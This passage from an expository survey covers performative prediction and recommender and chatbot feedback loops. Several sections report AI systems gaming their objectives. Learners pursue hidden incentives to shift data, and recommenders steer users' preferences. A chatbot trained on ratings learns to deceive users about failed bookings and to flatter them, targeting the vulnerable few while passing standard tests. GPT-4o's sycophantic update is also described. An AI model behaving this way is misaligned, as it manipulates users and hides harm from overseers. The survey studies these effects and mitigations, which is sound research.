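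A designer who retrains should therefore leave each model in place until people have adjusted to it. If borrowers take two years to adjust, each batch has to last longer than that. The designer also can't use the data from one model to judge all the others, which is the main convenience of retraining, so the search is slow, like the trial-and-error methods described earlier.

### Weaker limits on the responder

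A fixed memory limit fits many populations badly. In the gradual response Brown and colleagues describe, an old model's influence shrinks every round but never reaches zero. Research from 2026 replaces the fixed limit with other restrictions.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed limit on memory can also be too weak. It studies games in which each player reacts to the history of both players' moves. A player who remembers only the last round can still stay hostile forever, by being hostile whenever its own last move was hostile. Liu and colleagues therefore require memory to fade exponentially. Given the last L rounds, earlier rounds can change the probability of a move only by a factor that rapidly approaches 1 as L grows. If the fading rate is one half, events more than nine rounds back change these probabilities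 by at most about 0.1 percent. Liu and colleagues also prove that no learner can keep this kind of regret low against opponents with perfect recall, so some such limit on memory is necessary.

Players can also cooperate while keeping this version of policy regret low. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who keep their external regret low end up always defecting, with a payoff of 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation and then copying the other's last move, they get 0.6 each. Tit-for-tat has high external regret, because defecting would have given a higher payoff against the moves the other player actually made. Its policy regret is low, because the other player would have retaliated.

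In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) gives an algorithm with policy regret of order √T and proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The result assumes that the responder has limited or geometrically fading memory and reacts smoothly, so that a small change of policy can't provoke a large change in behaviour. The algorithm keeps each policy for a period, discards the data from the first few rounds while the responder adjusts, and ends the period early if the data contradict its predictions. Those predictions come from an explicit model of the responder, fitted to past data, so the faster rate supports learning the response, not retraining without a model.

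Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, allow unlimited memory but limit how much the responder can react. The total effect of past choices on expected losses over T rounds must be at most a constant times √T, so external and policy regret can differ by no more than that amount. This rules out the responder with the permanent grudge, who changes the loss by 1 in every round, and most of the populations in this debate. With a constant of 1, the average effect over a million rounds can be at most 0.001 per round, so any lasting response of noticeable strength breaks the limit.

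With the COMPASS-Hedge algorithm, the designer names a trusted baseline, such as the standard treatment in a hospital. The algorithm's regret against this baseline hardly grows over time, whatever the data. Its regret against the best fixed choice grows roughly like √T in the worst case, and far more slowly if the losses are random draws from a fixed distribution. The designer doesn't have to decide beforehand which case to expect.

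### When the world changes as well

The theory of retraining so far assumes that nothing changes except in response to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let self-induced and external shift happen together. In round t, the data come from

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model doesn't affect and α_t is its share of the data. The stable model can now change from round to round, so they compare retraining with a moving sequence of stable models.

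External data dilute the response, which makes it easier for retraining to keep up with the stable model. The condition ρ < 1 becomes (1 − α)ρ < 1, where α is the smallest external share in any round. A response with ρ = 1.2 could make plain retraining diverge, but if at least a quarter of the data in every round are external, the effective value is at most 0.9. But the stable model moves whenever P_t does. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess risk of retraining, compared with the stable models, is at most a constant times the initial error plus the total distance the stable model moves.

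In the coin example, let μ = 0.2, and suppose that half of the time the event follows the forecast as before, while the other half it happens with an outside probability q. If q is 0.5, retraining settles at 0.556. If q then rises to 0.9 and stays there, the stable forecast becomes 0.778. The next two retrained forecasts are 0.756 and 0.776, so retraining nearly reaches the new stable forecast in two rounds.

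If q instead alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, each retrained forecast suits the previous round. The average risk is 0.346, far worse than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always announces 0.5. Fitting each forecast to all past data, as in Farina and Perdomo's version of retraining, would lead to a nearly constant forecast of 0.556 and an average risk of 0.247, but that forecaster would adapt very slowly to a lasting change in q. Choosing between recent data and all data therefore still requires a judgement about how the outside world changes.

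Lee and Zrnic also analyse a form of derivative-free optimisation that aims for the optimal model in each round. Its guarantee requires the performative risk to be convex in every round, which a strong response can prevent even if the loss is convex. A larger external share makes convexity more likely, but can also make the optimal model move more.

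## Keeping a learner from gaining by changing people

So far, the gap between a stable model and the optimal one has counted as lost performance. Some AI safety researchers worry more about the optimal model, because a system that learns how people respond may lower its loss by making them easier to predict or please. A designer may then prefer a model that changes people less, even if its performative risk is somewhat higher.

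The responsive coin shows the problem when μ = 0.3. A forecaster who retrains settles on 0.714, which matches the event's resulting probability. The optimal forecast is 0.875, which raises the probability to 0.7625. That forecast is too high by 0.11, but its risk is lower, at 0.194 instead of 0.204. An event that happens 76 percent of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 71 percent of the time, and that gain outweighs the penalty for the error.

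Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning from steering with a simple identity. If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a new model θ is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D) is the expected loss of θ on data from D. Learning lowers the first term, and the term in brackets is the effect of steering. When the forecaster moves from 0.714 to 0.875, the first term rises from 0.204 to 0.230, because the new forecast fits the existing data worse. Steering then takes off 0.036. The whole improvement comes from changing the coin.

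This is harmless with a coin, but if the event is a reader's click on an angry political story, the same calculation favours a recommender that makes the reader click on such stories more reliably. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that a firm with enough influence over people can steer them to produce whatever data it prefers, and that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, not just accuracy.

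A designer who searches for the optimal model will therefore steer people whenever doing so lowers the loss. Worst-case design steers too, because it also minimises the loss on data that the model itself causes. The worst-case forecast of 0.5625, which guards against μ = 0.1, is slightly above the stable forecast of 0.556 for that value. It steers less only because the forecaster is preparing for a weak response.

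### Incentives that a change of training can reveal

Krueger and colleagues asked when a learner will find such gains without anyone intending it. In their terms, an incentive to shift the data is present if the shift would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to act on it more often than by chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if the learner actually shifts the data.

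A recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Training on one click at a time hides this incentive from the learner, because nothing connects today's recommendation with who visits next month. Good behaviour doesn't prove that an incentive is hidden, because the learner may be too weak to pursue it or may not have found it yet.

Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", problems so small that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive its training reveals. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be zero in the next round. The learner fails the test if it accepts an extra squared error of about 0.25 now to make the next round easier.

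The second test is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is acting on a long-term incentive the designer meant to exclude.

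Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The performance measure stayed the same, but the learners now failed often, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. A learner that had made its own later rounds easier had a better score by the next replacement, so the procedure copied it.

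The failures continued even when selection took place after every round, so a longer horizon is not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues think the procedure was also exploiting a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before and is receiving the benefit. To check this, they tried Q-learning without a population. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, and here it counted only the current reward, but in 3 of 5 runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, which pays 0, and defection after defection, which pays −0.5. This kept the estimated values of the two actions close together, although defecting pays more in any given round.

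Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next round easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the first learner gains no advantage in the selection. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20 percent.

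### The news simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. At each step a reader arrives, and the recommender chooses which type of article to show at the top of the page. Readers who like the article visit more often, and readers who don't like it visit less often. Either way, the reader becomes more interested in the topic shown. Self-induced shift is therefore built into the simulation, and the experiment tests only whether population-based training adds to it.

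Over 20 runs, recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically made up the whole audience. Since an accurate recommender may change readers more in any case, Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy and more above it, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit the incentive to change readers. If that is also true of real systems, a designer who tests a weak model could wrongly conclude that the training method is harmless.

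Context swapping failed in this simulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found that swapping at first slowed learning, which slowed the change in readers' interests. But practice in varied environments eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows each reader the same topic more often, so readers' interests ended up changing more than without swapping. Each learner also eventually returns to the same copies, so swapping only weakens the incentive.

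### Cutting the path through people's preferences

Farquhar and colleagues start by naming the part of the world that the learner should not use as a means to an end. They call this part delicate if it is hard to say which of its states are good, and easy to do damage by influencing it deliberately. A reader's political views are an example. Ordinary training chooses the action a with the highest value of U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the delicate state that the action leads to. A path-specific objective replaces this with

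U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the state that some default action ā would have led to. The learner still gets credit for everything else it achieves, but none for what it achieves by changing Z.

In one example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the reward is instead calculated as though the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent still takes the short way, because its objective allows it to respond to where the person actually is.

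For the coin, the delicate state is the event's probability. With μ = 0.3 and a default forecast of 0.5, that probability would be 0.65, so the path-specific forecast is 0.65. Announcing this forecast raises the probability to 0.695, and the risk is 0.214. The forecaster has given up some accuracy and no longer gains by changing the event's probability, but its forecast still changes it.

Retraining applies the same idea, but the default is always the model currently in use, so the learner gains nothing from steering in any single round. Over many rounds, the forecast still rises from 0.5 to 0.714 and raises the event's probability as it does.

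Farquhar and colleagues tried three defaults in the news simulation. In the first, readers' interests stayed as they were at the start. In the second, their favourite topics became slightly more popular at each step, and in the third, a random recommender chose the articles. Over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time.

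Readers' interests still drifted. Even a completely random recommender caused some drift, because readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. A path-specific objective makes a system safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political views may be stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove that a system is stable.

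The method also depends on knowing what the default would have led to. Farquhar and colleagues explain that when effects extend over more than one step, experiments alone can't establish this, and the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. A designer who distrusts response models therefore still needs one to use this method, unless they choose a crude default such as "nothing changes".

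### Predicting the change before deployment

A response model can instead serve as a warning system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on records of what a recommender showed and what users chose. The network infers each user's preferences and predicts how they would develop under a recommender not yet deployed. The method assumes how preferences turn into choices, but learns from the data how preferences change.

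The designer then compares the predicted change with changes that seem safe. Carroll and colleagues use two: preferences that stay as they were, and preferences that develop under a recommender that picks items at random, which they call natural. They train the new recommender to maximise

E[r(u_now) + ν₁r(u_start) + ν₂r(u_natural)].

Here r(u) is the value of the user's chosen items, judged by the preferences u, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. An item gets full credit only if the user would also have liked it without the recommender's influence.

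They tested this on simulated users whose choices are more predictable when their preferences lie in certain regions. A recommender can therefore increase engagement by shifting their preferences into those regions. The table gives results for recommenders trained directly on these users, some to maximise immediate reward and others to maximise total reward over time.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
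|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term reward, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate reward, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term reward, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one by recommending items that had no value by the users' original preferences. The short-sighted recommender changed people in the same direction, but less. The penalty made the long-term recommender's choices far better by the two outside standards and reduced its engagement by 30 percent. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is weak evidence of success because the penalised recommender was trained on exactly that sum.

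In a harder test, Carroll and colleagues gave the designer only a learned model of the users. They trained recommenders on that model and then tried them on the true simulated users. The penalised recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked. The learned model had predicted 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly and was badly wrong only about the unpenalised one, which changed people most. Such a recommender takes users furthest from anything in the training records, so a designer should expect a response model to be least reliable for the recommenders that most need a warning.

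Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that real users' preferences change in more complicated ways. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how often real recommenders manipulate people. A later section covers measurements of changing preferences on real platforms.

### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Language models can influence their own feedback within a single conversation. Companies have reason to train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations with other language models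 playing the users, those models rated the conversations, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on the ratings.

Within a few rounds, the learner had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. It encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. It played down the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.

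Only some of this involves changing people. Some users already wanted encouragement or agreement, and the chatbot earned its ratings by giving it to them. In the smoking example, it gained by changing what users did, because those who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking set-up is unrealistic, so the experiments are stronger evidence about flattery and deception than about manufactured preferences.

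They also found that the harm can be very selective. In one version, only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A designer who checks only average behaviour could miss such a problem.

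Two attempted fixes partly backfired. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the failure and started talking users out of the trip.

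These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, but the short horizon gave no protection. A short horizon can hide incentives from a learner when the reward comes later, but a flattered user gives a good rating straight away. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten exchanges and found no clear increase in harm, though they attribute this to unstable training.

Something similar has happened with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.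 Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in small-scale trials liked it. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

### How ratings turn into flattery

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies, then trains the language model to earn a high reward r without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised form the paper analyses, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where β measures how strongly training favours high-reward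 replies.

Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's false belief 20 percent of the time. If the reward for agreement is 1 higher than the reward for correction, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and the model then agrees 40 percent of the time. A small preference in the ratings can therefore double the rate of agreement. If the model had never agreed with the false belief, the rate would stay at zero.

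To measure how often rewards favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward and more truthful on the rest.

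They also derive the smallest correction that prevents any increase, a penalty on replies that agree with a false belief. In the example above, the penalty is 1, exactly the advantage that agreement had. In general it is

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing and correcting replies. The baseline is the original model, so whatever sycophancy it already had remains. The designer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and has to know which beliefs are false. This is feasible for arithmetic and much harder for advice about a marriage. Shapira and colleagues leave testing the correction to future work.

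Human ratings may contribute less to the problem than this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. In the collection where raters favored agreement most, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time. The difference was 8.6 points in the second collection and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. The preference for agreement varied most between collections when the user made a false moral or interpersonal claim. For these claims, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, but raters slightly preferred disagreement in a collection designed to capture diverse values.

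The two sets of findings are compatible. Most of Shapira and colleagues' questions also favoured correction, and a preference that is weak on average can be strong on particular questions. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another source of sycophancy, which removing user ratings from training would not prevent. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

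### A field experiment on covert persuasion

Flattery confirms what people already think, but the best evidence so far suggests that it is difficult for a chatbot to change their views in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, designed a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used a chatbot without these instructions, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

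The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a set of three questions, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than other users. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

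Users of the covert chatbot were also more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Training a system on engagement would then discourage this kind of persuasion.

The experiment limits what safety researchers can assume about casual influence, but it doesn't reproduce the danger that Krueger and colleagues describe. Velez and colleagues chose the topic and wrote the instructions, and the chatbot did not learn from its successes. A system that trained on users' responses could look for the people and subjects easiest to influence, as the simulated chatbot did with the 2 percent. It would also gain from any change that made people more predictable, whereas the experiment measured movement towards one chosen opinion.

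### Short horizons and disputed baselines

The simplest remedy is to train a system only on immediate results, so that it gains nothing from changing users to get better results later. Krueger and colleagues found that this can fail when the designer adds a tuning procedure, or even with plain Q-learning. Training only on immediate results also leaves out many of the things people value in a service, because those take time to appear.

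Developers, by contrast, have been moving towards rewards for long-term outcomes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the faulty update partly to too much focus on short-term feedback, and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards now used at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, including one for users who take up activities beyond their established interests. The rewards consistently improved engagement and retention in randomised tests. But a system with such a reward gains when people's behaviour changes, and the reward alone doesn't distinguish a user who has discovered gardening from one who has picked up a bad habit.

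Some influence is welcome, including some that changes what people prefer. Krueger and colleagues note that people change their preferences in response to good arguments and evidence, and that a designer shouldn't want to prevent this. They therefore prefer a system with no incentive to change preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them. Penalizing any change in a user's original tastes would discourage a music service from making recommendations that help the user enjoy new kinds of music.

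Budgets for influence are more flexible. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one limit on how far a system may move a person's preferences in a single step and another for a whole period. Both limits apply to the distance from a baseline, which is how the preferences would have developed under some reference policy. The paper acknowledges that the right reference depends on culture and on the person's stage of development.

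Carroll and colleagues' "natural" preferences illustrate the difficulty. The researchers would ideally compare a recommender's users with people who could look through all the content and choose freely. Since no such people exist, they use a random recommender instead. But a random feed also shapes tastes, and it may be full of whatever producers make most of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining good behaviour for a system whose users' preferences can change. Each either allows influence users would not want or is too cautious.

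The choice of baseline can matter more than the size of the budget. Suppose a forecaster with μ = 0.3 may move the event's probability by at most 0.05. If the baseline is the probability after a forecast of 0.5, which is 0.65, the forecast can go up to 0.667, with a risk of 0.211. If the baseline is the probability without any response, which is 0.5, the forecast can't go above 0.167, and the risk is 0.394. More data on the coin would improve the estimate of μ but would not settle which baseline is right.

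## How wrong can a response model be before caution wins?

A designer who only wants accurate predictions, and isn't worried about influencing people, still has to decide how far to trust an estimate of their response. Two theorems from earlier sections are consistent, though they seem to give opposite advice, because they measure the error in that estimate differently and assume different things about the population and what the designer can observe. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that the slightest error about how hard it is for people to change their features can ruin a classifier, while Lin and Zrnic prove that the harm from a wrong response model is at most proportional to its error.

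### Why both theorems hold

Lin and Zrnic compare the data the response model predicts with the data that actually appear. One of their measures is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most η for every model that might be deployed, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the excess risk with unlimited data is at most 2η.

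Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider an error in a parameter, the cost of changing a feature, and a small error in a parameter can mean a large distance between distributions. In the earlier bank example, everyone who would repay has a score of 61 and the cut-off is 70. If applicants can add 10 points, these people all appear in the data with a score of 70, but if they can add only 5, they all stay at 61. When half the applicants would repay, the total variation distance between the two distributions is one half, and Lin and Zrnic's upper bound on the excess risk is 1. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here and doesn't contradict Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's result.

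When people's scores are spread out, a small error in the assumed reach causes only a small error in the predicted distribution. Let φ be the largest share of people per point anywhere on the scale. Lin and Zrnic show that changing the assumed reach by s points changes the predicted distribution by at most φs. Suppose scores are spread evenly over 300 points and the lender misjudges the reach by 5. The data differ from the prediction by at most 1.7 percent, so the excess error rate is at most 3.3 percentage points. The actual excess is 1.7 percentage points, because the lender makes the wrong decision for people in one 5-point band. In the bank example, where everyone in a group has the same score, φ has no upper limit.

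Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also choose a population that is sensitive to the error, while Lin and Zrnic take the population as given. A lender with old records can often tell whether its own population is that sensitive by counting the applicants whose scores are close enough to the planned cut-off for an error in the reach to matter.

Lin and Zrnic's designer can deploy a range of models and observe the results, while Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's designer has to commit to one. Trying a cut-off of 70 once would show the bank whether good applicants can reach it. But small errors are not always ruinous when trials are impossible. Kirev and colleagues consider designers who have only old data and know the response to within ranges of total width w. They prove an upper limit on the excess risk that, like their lower limit, is proportional to w, apart from the error due to limited data. The unknown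 numbers in their response model act directly on the probability of an outcome, so a small error in them changes the distribution only slightly.

### What a wrong guess costs the coin forecaster

Even when the loss from using a wrong response model is proportional to the model's error, it can exceed the benefit of modelling the response. In the coin example, the event has probability 0.5 + μθ after a forecast of θ. The table gives the risk of each strategy for a forecaster who believes μ is between 0.1 and 0.3.

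| Strategy | Forecast | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the feedback | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Worst-case | 0.5625 | 0.247 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| Plug-in, assuming μ = 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.256 | 0.233 | 0.211 |
| Plug-in, assuming μ = 0.3 | 0.875 | 0.325 | 0.259 | 0.194 |
| Retraining, after settling | 0.556, 0.625 or 0.714 | 0.247 | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| Plug-in with the true μ | 0.5625, 0.667 or 0.875 | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.194 |

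Overestimating the feedback can be worse than ignoring it. A forecaster who assumes 0.3 does worse than one who always announces 0.5, both when μ is 0.1 and when it is 0.2. In general, a forecast θ above 0.5 beats 0.5 only if μ is greater than (θ − 0.5)/(2θ). For the plug-in forecast based on an assumed value b, up to one third, this condition becomes

μ > b/(2(1 − b)).

A forecaster who assumes 0.2 therefore needs the true value to be above 0.125, and one who assumes 0.3 needs it to be above 0.214. Underestimating a positive μ is safer, because the forecast then always improves on 0.5.

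The cost of the error is lopsided too. Compared with the optimal forecast, the plug-in forecast has an excess risk of

(b − μ)²/(4(1 − 2b)²(1 − 2μ)),

as long as b and μ are both at most one third. If μ is 0.2, assuming 0.1 costs 0.007 and assuming 0.3 costs 0.026, four times as much. A higher assumed value flattens the curve of calculated risk, so the forecast that minimises it moves further. Zhang and colleagues limit the distance between the plug-in model and the optimal one by the misspecification, but they need the risk to be strongly convex. The coin's risk has a curvature of 2(1 − 2μ), which falls as the response gets stronger, so a given error moves the forecast most when the feedback is strong.

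These results are consistent with Lin and Zrnic's theorem, which for the coin limits the excess risk to twice the error in μ. For a forecaster who assumes 0.3 when μ is 0.1, the limit is 0.4 and the actual excess is 0.078. But even a perfect response model improves on a forecast of 0.5 by only 0.003 when μ is 0.1, rising to 0.017 when μ is 0.2 and 0.056 when μ is 0.3. When the response is weak, even a modest error in the model can therefore add more risk than a perfect model would remove.

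The worst-case forecast is the same as the plug-in forecast for μ = 0.1, the weakest response the forecaster considers possible. It beats the forecast that assumes 0.2 whenever the true μ is below 0.157, and the one that assumes 0.3 whenever μ is below 0.233. In both cases, the worst-case forecast is better once the forecaster overestimates the response by a little more than a quarter. That figure would change with the range of responses considered possible, since a forecaster who included 0.05 would make a more cautious worst-case forecast.

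Retraining is almost as good as knowing μ when the feedback is weak. Its excess risk is less than 0.0001 when μ is 0.1, about 0.001 when μ is 0.2 and 0.010 when μ is 0.3. For small μ, the excess risk grows roughly with the fourth power of μ. Retraining matches the worst-case forecast to three decimal places when μ is 0.1 and beats it at the two higher values, so on this coin the case for caution depends on having only one attempt. That conclusion doesn't hold for every response, because retraining led to the worst model available for the news site that kept cutting its local coverage.

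### A margin of safety around the estimate

A designer can also estimate the response and then guard against being somewhat wrong about it. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from an estimated distribution map D̂ and build an uncertainty set around it. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = E[log(Q(z)/P(z))], with z drawn from Q,

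which is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as Q makes events common that are rare under P. The set, called a KL ball, contains every map D̃ for which KL(D̃(θ)‖D̂(θ)) is at most r for every model θ. The radius r is the designer's allowance for error. Xue and Sun then choose the model with the lowest worst-case risk over the ball. If the true map lies inside, the model's real risk cannot exceed this worst-case value.

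The true response can have a different form from the estimate and still lie in the ball. For the coin, the ball includes responses that aren't straight lines, such as the one in an earlier example with a θ² term that the plug-in forecaster left out.

Searching all these maps directly would be impossible, but the worst-case risk of a model θ equals the smallest value, over positive numbers κ, of

κ log E[e^(ℓ(z; θ)/κ)] + κr, with z drawn from D̂(θ).

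This dual formula replaces the search over distributions with a search for one number. The worst distribution in the ball is an exponentially tilted version of the estimate. Tilting multiplies the probability of each data point by e^(ℓ/κ) and rescales the total to 1. Suppose the response model predicts a loss of 1 in 10 percent of cases and 0 in the rest. With κ = 1, tilting multiplies the weight of the bad cases by 2.72 and raises their share to 23.2 percent. The tilted distribution has a KL divergence of 0.073 from the estimate, so the worst-case risk for a radius of 0.073 is 0.232. Putting κ = 1 and r = 0.073 into the formula gives the same figure.

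To find the robust model, the designer alternates between adjusting κ and θ. With κ fixed, choosing θ is an ordinary performative problem with e^(ℓ/κ) as the loss, so existing plug-in methods still work. The designer can also fix 1/κ, which Xue and Sun call the tilt, instead of choosing a radius. A tilt close to zero gives the plain plug-in model, and a larger one puts more weight on the worst losses.

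For the coin with an estimated μ of 0.2, the robust forecast falls from 0.667 at a radius of zero to about 0.63 at 0.001 and 0.55 at 0.01. Once the radius exceeds about 0.02, the forecast is 0.5. The estimated probability of the event after a forecast of 0.5 is 0.6, but a radius of 0.02 is just large enough to allow a fair coin. The forecaster can then no longer rely on any response, and makes the same forecast as someone who ignores the feedback.

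Xue and Sun also compare upper bounds on the excess risk. For the plain plug-in model, the bound depends on the response model's largest error over all θ, including models the designer would never deploy. For the robust model, the bound shrinks in proportion to √r, and the ball needs to cover only the data which that model actually produces. If those data lie outside the ball, the bound grows with their distance from it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjectured that the guarantee for their own uncertainty set would weaken gradually in a similar way. However, Xue and Sun's proofs treat the estimated and true risks of the optimal model as equal, so the bounds for the robust model need an extra term for the difference.

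### Choosing the radius

Too large a radius makes the robust model worse than the plain plug-in model, and a very small one gives little protection. Xue and Sun describe a "sweet spot" in between. A radius such as 0.01 means little to a lender, so they suggest ways to derive the radius from something the designer knows.

A designer who can list the plausible responses can start with a small radius and find the robust model for it. The designer then calculates what data each response would produce under that model and checks whether the ball contains all the resulting distributions. If it does not, the designer increases the radius and tries again. For a coin forecaster who estimates μ as 0.2 and considers values from 0.1 to 0.3 plausible, this procedure gives a radius of about 0.007 and a forecast of 0.57. That is close to the worst-case forecast of 0.5625 because both guard against much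 the same responses.

A designer with a small sample from the people who matter most can instead try several radii and keep the one whose model does best on the sample. The designer must also know how the people in the sample would respond to each candidate model, as Xue and Sun assume in their test of this method.

Without such a sample, the designer has to rely on prior beliefs. Suppose a lender has data on the whole population and wants to protect a minority that makes up at least a fifth of it. A radius of log 5, about 1.61, is always enough to include the minority's data. Xue and Sun warn that this radius may be too cautious. In their test on credit records, a radius of 0.04 gave useful protection.

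### Tests on simulated responses

That test used a public set of credit records, with equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters. Applicants could change three of their nine features, and shifted each in proportion to the classifier's weight on it. The designer assumed a response strength of 0.5, but the true strength could be anywhere in a range around 0.5, at its widest from 0 to 1. A larger radius made the classifier's performance more even across the range. The robust classifier's worst-case advantage was greatest when the range was wide, and the radius from the first calibration method achieved much of that advantage.

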